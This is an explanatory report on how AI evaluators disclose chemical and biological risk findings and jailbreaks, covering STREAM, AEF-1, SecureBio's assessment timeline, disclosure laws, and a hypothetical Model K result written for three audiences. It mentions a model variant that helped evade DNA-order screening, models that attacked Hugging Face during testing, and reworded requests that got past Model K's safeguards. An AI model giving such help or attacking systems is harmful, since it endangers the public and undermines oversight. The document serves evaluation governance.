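The Forum and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also differ on who should be told about a jailbreak. The Forum would tell the developer and perhaps a few others. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators could securely send the method to the developer or to government institutes in a ten-member international network. More institutes could then check whether the method works on other models, but it could also leak from more places. The Forum's advice reflects the views of its member companies, which have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep their models' weaknesses private.

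### What STREAM asks developers to report

The proposed standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more specific about the public report. It draws on consultation with 23 experts and lists 28 items, in six groups, to report for each chemical or biological benchmark.

| Group | Items | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The skill and threat model concerned, the results that would rule a dangerous skill in or out, and an example question with an answer |
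| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, how the writers made and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in place and the elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
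| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how testers got their best performance, or why there is no human baseline and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have disproved it, expected near-term performance, the time allowed to study results before release, and notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives, so a benchmark with human graders and a human baseline, for example, has to meet only 23 of the 28. The developer gets one point for fully meeting an item and half a point for meeting its minimum. For the item on ruling a skill in or out, the minimum is to state whether the score could be strong evidence either way. To get the full point, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

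All the evidence has to appear in one document, because readers shouldn't have to search for it. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that is in the benchmark's original paper but not in the developer's own report.

STREAM deals with hazardous details in two ways, the first of which is to redact them while still showing what kind of task the test sets. In its invented example, a question asks how to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the characteristic blacked out. Almost all of the sample answer is blacked out too, but a note describes the missing protocol as about 600 words in four steps. Another note puts the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can tell that the test demands long, detailed answers and that this question is fairly typical, without learning anything about the pathogen.

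The second way is attestation, in which a developer leaves a sensitive item out of the public report but gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer loses no points if the report includes a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on the statement. If the body wrote only "We received the threat model", readers would learn only that a threat model exists. They would learn much more if the body added "and agree that the test covers its main bottleneck".

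A developer could satisfy every item on STREAM by carefully documenting a badly designed benchmark, so full marks don't mean that a model is safe or even that its tests are good. But the documentation would give readers enough information to see that the benchmark was badly designed.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the other two lacked, so developers could improve their reports considerably just by including the kinds of details their competitors already disclose.

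### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

Readers of an outside evaluator's report also need to know whether the developer influenced it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, published a standard and checklist for this, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded the network and chairs it. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard in five areas:

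- **Access:** it asks for versions close to the final product and versions without safeguards, and discloses which ones it received.
- **Conflicts of interest:** it may accept money to cover its costs, but never money that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding.
- **Control of the analysis:** it chooses the methods and writes its own public report.
- **Openness:** it publishes its results, the tools and settings it used, and how long it had access.
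- **Sensitive information:** it withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove a result just because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio also promises to state whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers can tell whether the missing text is only a trade secret or includes an important finding.

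The rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to work there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer to the checklist question was still no. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman's account relies on those disclosures.

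AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment because of it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

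Few people can test these models well, and many of them have worked for a developer, so stricter bans could exclude testers who are hard to replace. Stricter disclosure would take very little effort, because a question about the past four years and any current job talks would fit into a document that already runs to about 19 pages.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its senior staff. It calls on companies to let these evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering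 report.

A time limit on a redaction works well for a software flaw that the developer will fix, or for a product plan that will soon be public. It works less well for dangerous biology, because instructions for handling a pathogen could be just as useful to an attacker in five years. Evaluators would need to renew some redactions or make them permanent.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, by date

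SecureBio's dates show how results moved from the evaluator to the developer and then to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had SecureBio's results |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model | Nobody yet |
| 30 October | It sends preliminary findings | OpenAI |
| 6 November | It receives updated versions, close to the planned product | OpenAI |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report | OpenAI |
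| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | OpenAI, plus readers of anything OpenAI chose to publish |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and a full technical report | Everyone |

The preliminary findings had the greatest practical effect. One was that an early variant rarely refused to help evade DNA-order screening, and OpenAI responded with a variant that always refused. If SecureBio had reported only at the end, OpenAI would have had four days before release to make and test that change. STREAM's item on the time allowed to study results would show readers such a short interval.

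By December the public could read about the refusal problem, the scores of the different variants and the access dates. The technical report also reviews the assessment against AEF-1. The problem became public after OpenAI had changed the model, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep a specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it.

OpenAI received the preliminary and final reports weeks before the public saw SecureBio's account. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests, and some entire tasks, from everyone outside the organisation, including OpenAI. It decides what is too hazardous to publish partly by checking whether the material is among the questions that models should refuse under BioTIER. It also consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

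The 15 days between the release and SecureBio's account are harder to justify. People were already using the model, and SecureBio had finished its report before the release. The developer's review for confidential information takes time, but the two sides could agree in advance to complete it by release day. SecureBio says it publishes alongside the company's report so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

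### What the law requires

Most of these rules are voluntary. Legal duties fall mainly on developers, and they cover much less detail than STREAM does.

| Rule | What developers report, and to whom | What they may leave out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A report on each of the riskiest models to the EU's AI Office, serious incidents to the same office, and a public summary where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires. From the summary, anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The underlying duties since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
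| California's SB 53 | A public report with each new frontier model, and safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Details whose release would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Public documents much like California's, and safety incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 |

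The EU Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Code's main strength is that the regulator sees nearly everything. The developer's report must include test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better evidence than a single example the developer picked. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish up to 15 working days later. The Code also expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

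California's SB 53 relies more on the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably satisfy this with a few paragraphs, whereas following STREAM would require an account of each test. SB 53 does improve on ordinary secrecy by requiring a developer that redacts something to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

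The large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company. These summaries could reveal dangers that a report on a released product would miss. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's general deadline is 72 hours. Under the EU Code, the first report is due in two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A high benchmark score alone doesn't trigger any of these deadlines, so a developer whose model suddenly outperforms every virologist can wait until the model's release to report it.

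### Sharing between developers and between governments

If one company finds that its model can guide novices past a bottleneck, other companies with models of similar ability should test for the same thing before their next release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore includes other developers in its trusted networks. It also suggests that companies might share their private test sets with one another so that they can compare models on the same questions.

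Companies that exchange test sets would need protection against contamination. SecureBio forbids companies by contract to train on any part of its tests, and it compares models' scores on shared and unshared tasks.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. The Forum's examples of who should learn the details are the model's developer, deployer and evaluator, and national security groups. Competitors aren't among these examples, but a competitor whose model has the same weakness would meet the Forum's general test, which is whether the information matters to a decision the recipient has to make.

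Governments discuss evaluations through their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. They formed the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have since renamed it and concentrated on the science of testing.

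The network's published work deals more with common methods than with exchanging secret results. The US institute, then called CAISI, reported hosting members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated tests (CAISI, 2026). In its account of the network's discussions, AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question and notes that the tension between openness and safety is smaller for harmless skills and public benchmarks. The Canadian advice, which followed as one of a series of posts by members, does not oblige an institute to pass on a finding.

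National interests may also limit sharing. CAISI said it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network, and most of the leading developers are American. An institute might hesitate to tell nine other members about a serious weakness in its own country's best model, especially before the developer has fixed it.

An evaluator's contract can prevent sharing too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers and evaluators agree in advance on access, the handling of information, independence and legal protection. The agreement is the best place to name the governments and other evaluators who may see a dangerous result, because the developer has a strong reason to refuse permission once testers have found one.

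### One result written three ways

Suppose an independent evaluator tests Model K before release. With safeguards removed, the model correctly answers 124 of 200 private questions (62%) about why laboratory cultures fail, compared with an average of 40% for specialists. With safeguards on, it refuses all 50 dangerous requests that the testers make directly, but it complies in 6 of 20 attempts when they reword the requests in a certain way. The developer is working on a fix.

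The public version gives the score, its uncertainty and its limits:

> We tested how well Model K could work out why laboratory cultures fail, which we believe is a major obstacle for novices. With safeguards removed, it answered 62% of 200 private questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 55% to 69%). Twelve specialists with internet access averaged 40%. Before the test, we decided to treat this obstacle as weakened if the model scored above 40%. Written questions cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. We had access for three weeks and spent about 60 hours on elicitation. The developer paid our costs. We are withholding our results on the model's safeguards until 1 September, and they could change a reader's view of the risk.

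The evaluator leaves out the 50 refusals. That figure is true, but reporting it without the 6 successful jailbreaks would make the model look safer than the evaluator knows it to be. The last sentence hints at a problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice, read strictly, might not allow that until the problem is fixed. The hint reveals little to attackers, who try to jailbreak new models anyway, and it warns everyone else not to assume that the safeguards work.

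A peer evaluator needs enough detail to repeat the test:

> The public report is attached. Model K answered 41 of 50 questions correctly on contamination, 35 of 50 on growth conditions, 30 of 50 on equipment and 18 of 50 on measurement. We ran each question once, at the highest reasoning effort and with web search off. Two graders worked separately and agreed on 188 of the 200 answers. The appendix has our prompts, grading rules, threat model and 40 of the questions. Please run the questions only under a contract that stops the developer from training on them, and do not pass them on. We would especially like you to check the measurement questions, because we suspect some of our answers are wrong.

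The peer doesn't need the jailbreak to check the score, so the evaluator leaves it out. The government version puts the decision first:

> We recommend that the developer delay Model K's release, planned for 1 June, until we have retested its safeguards. The model refused all 50 dangerous requests we made directly. When we reworded such requests in a particular way, it gave usable help in 6 of 20 attempts. The developer has had the method since 4 May and expects to fix the problem by 20 May. With safeguards removed, the model outscored specialists on laboratory troubleshooting, 62% to 40%. We do not know whether it would help a novice in practice, and a trial would take about six months. The sealed annex describes the method and lists everyone who has seen it. We ask that you check with us before sharing it with another agency or government.

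If the retest shows that the fix works, the evaluator can add the safeguard results, including the 6 successes in 20 attempts, to the public report before September. The exact wording of the jailbreak should stay private for longer, because it may still work on other companies' models.
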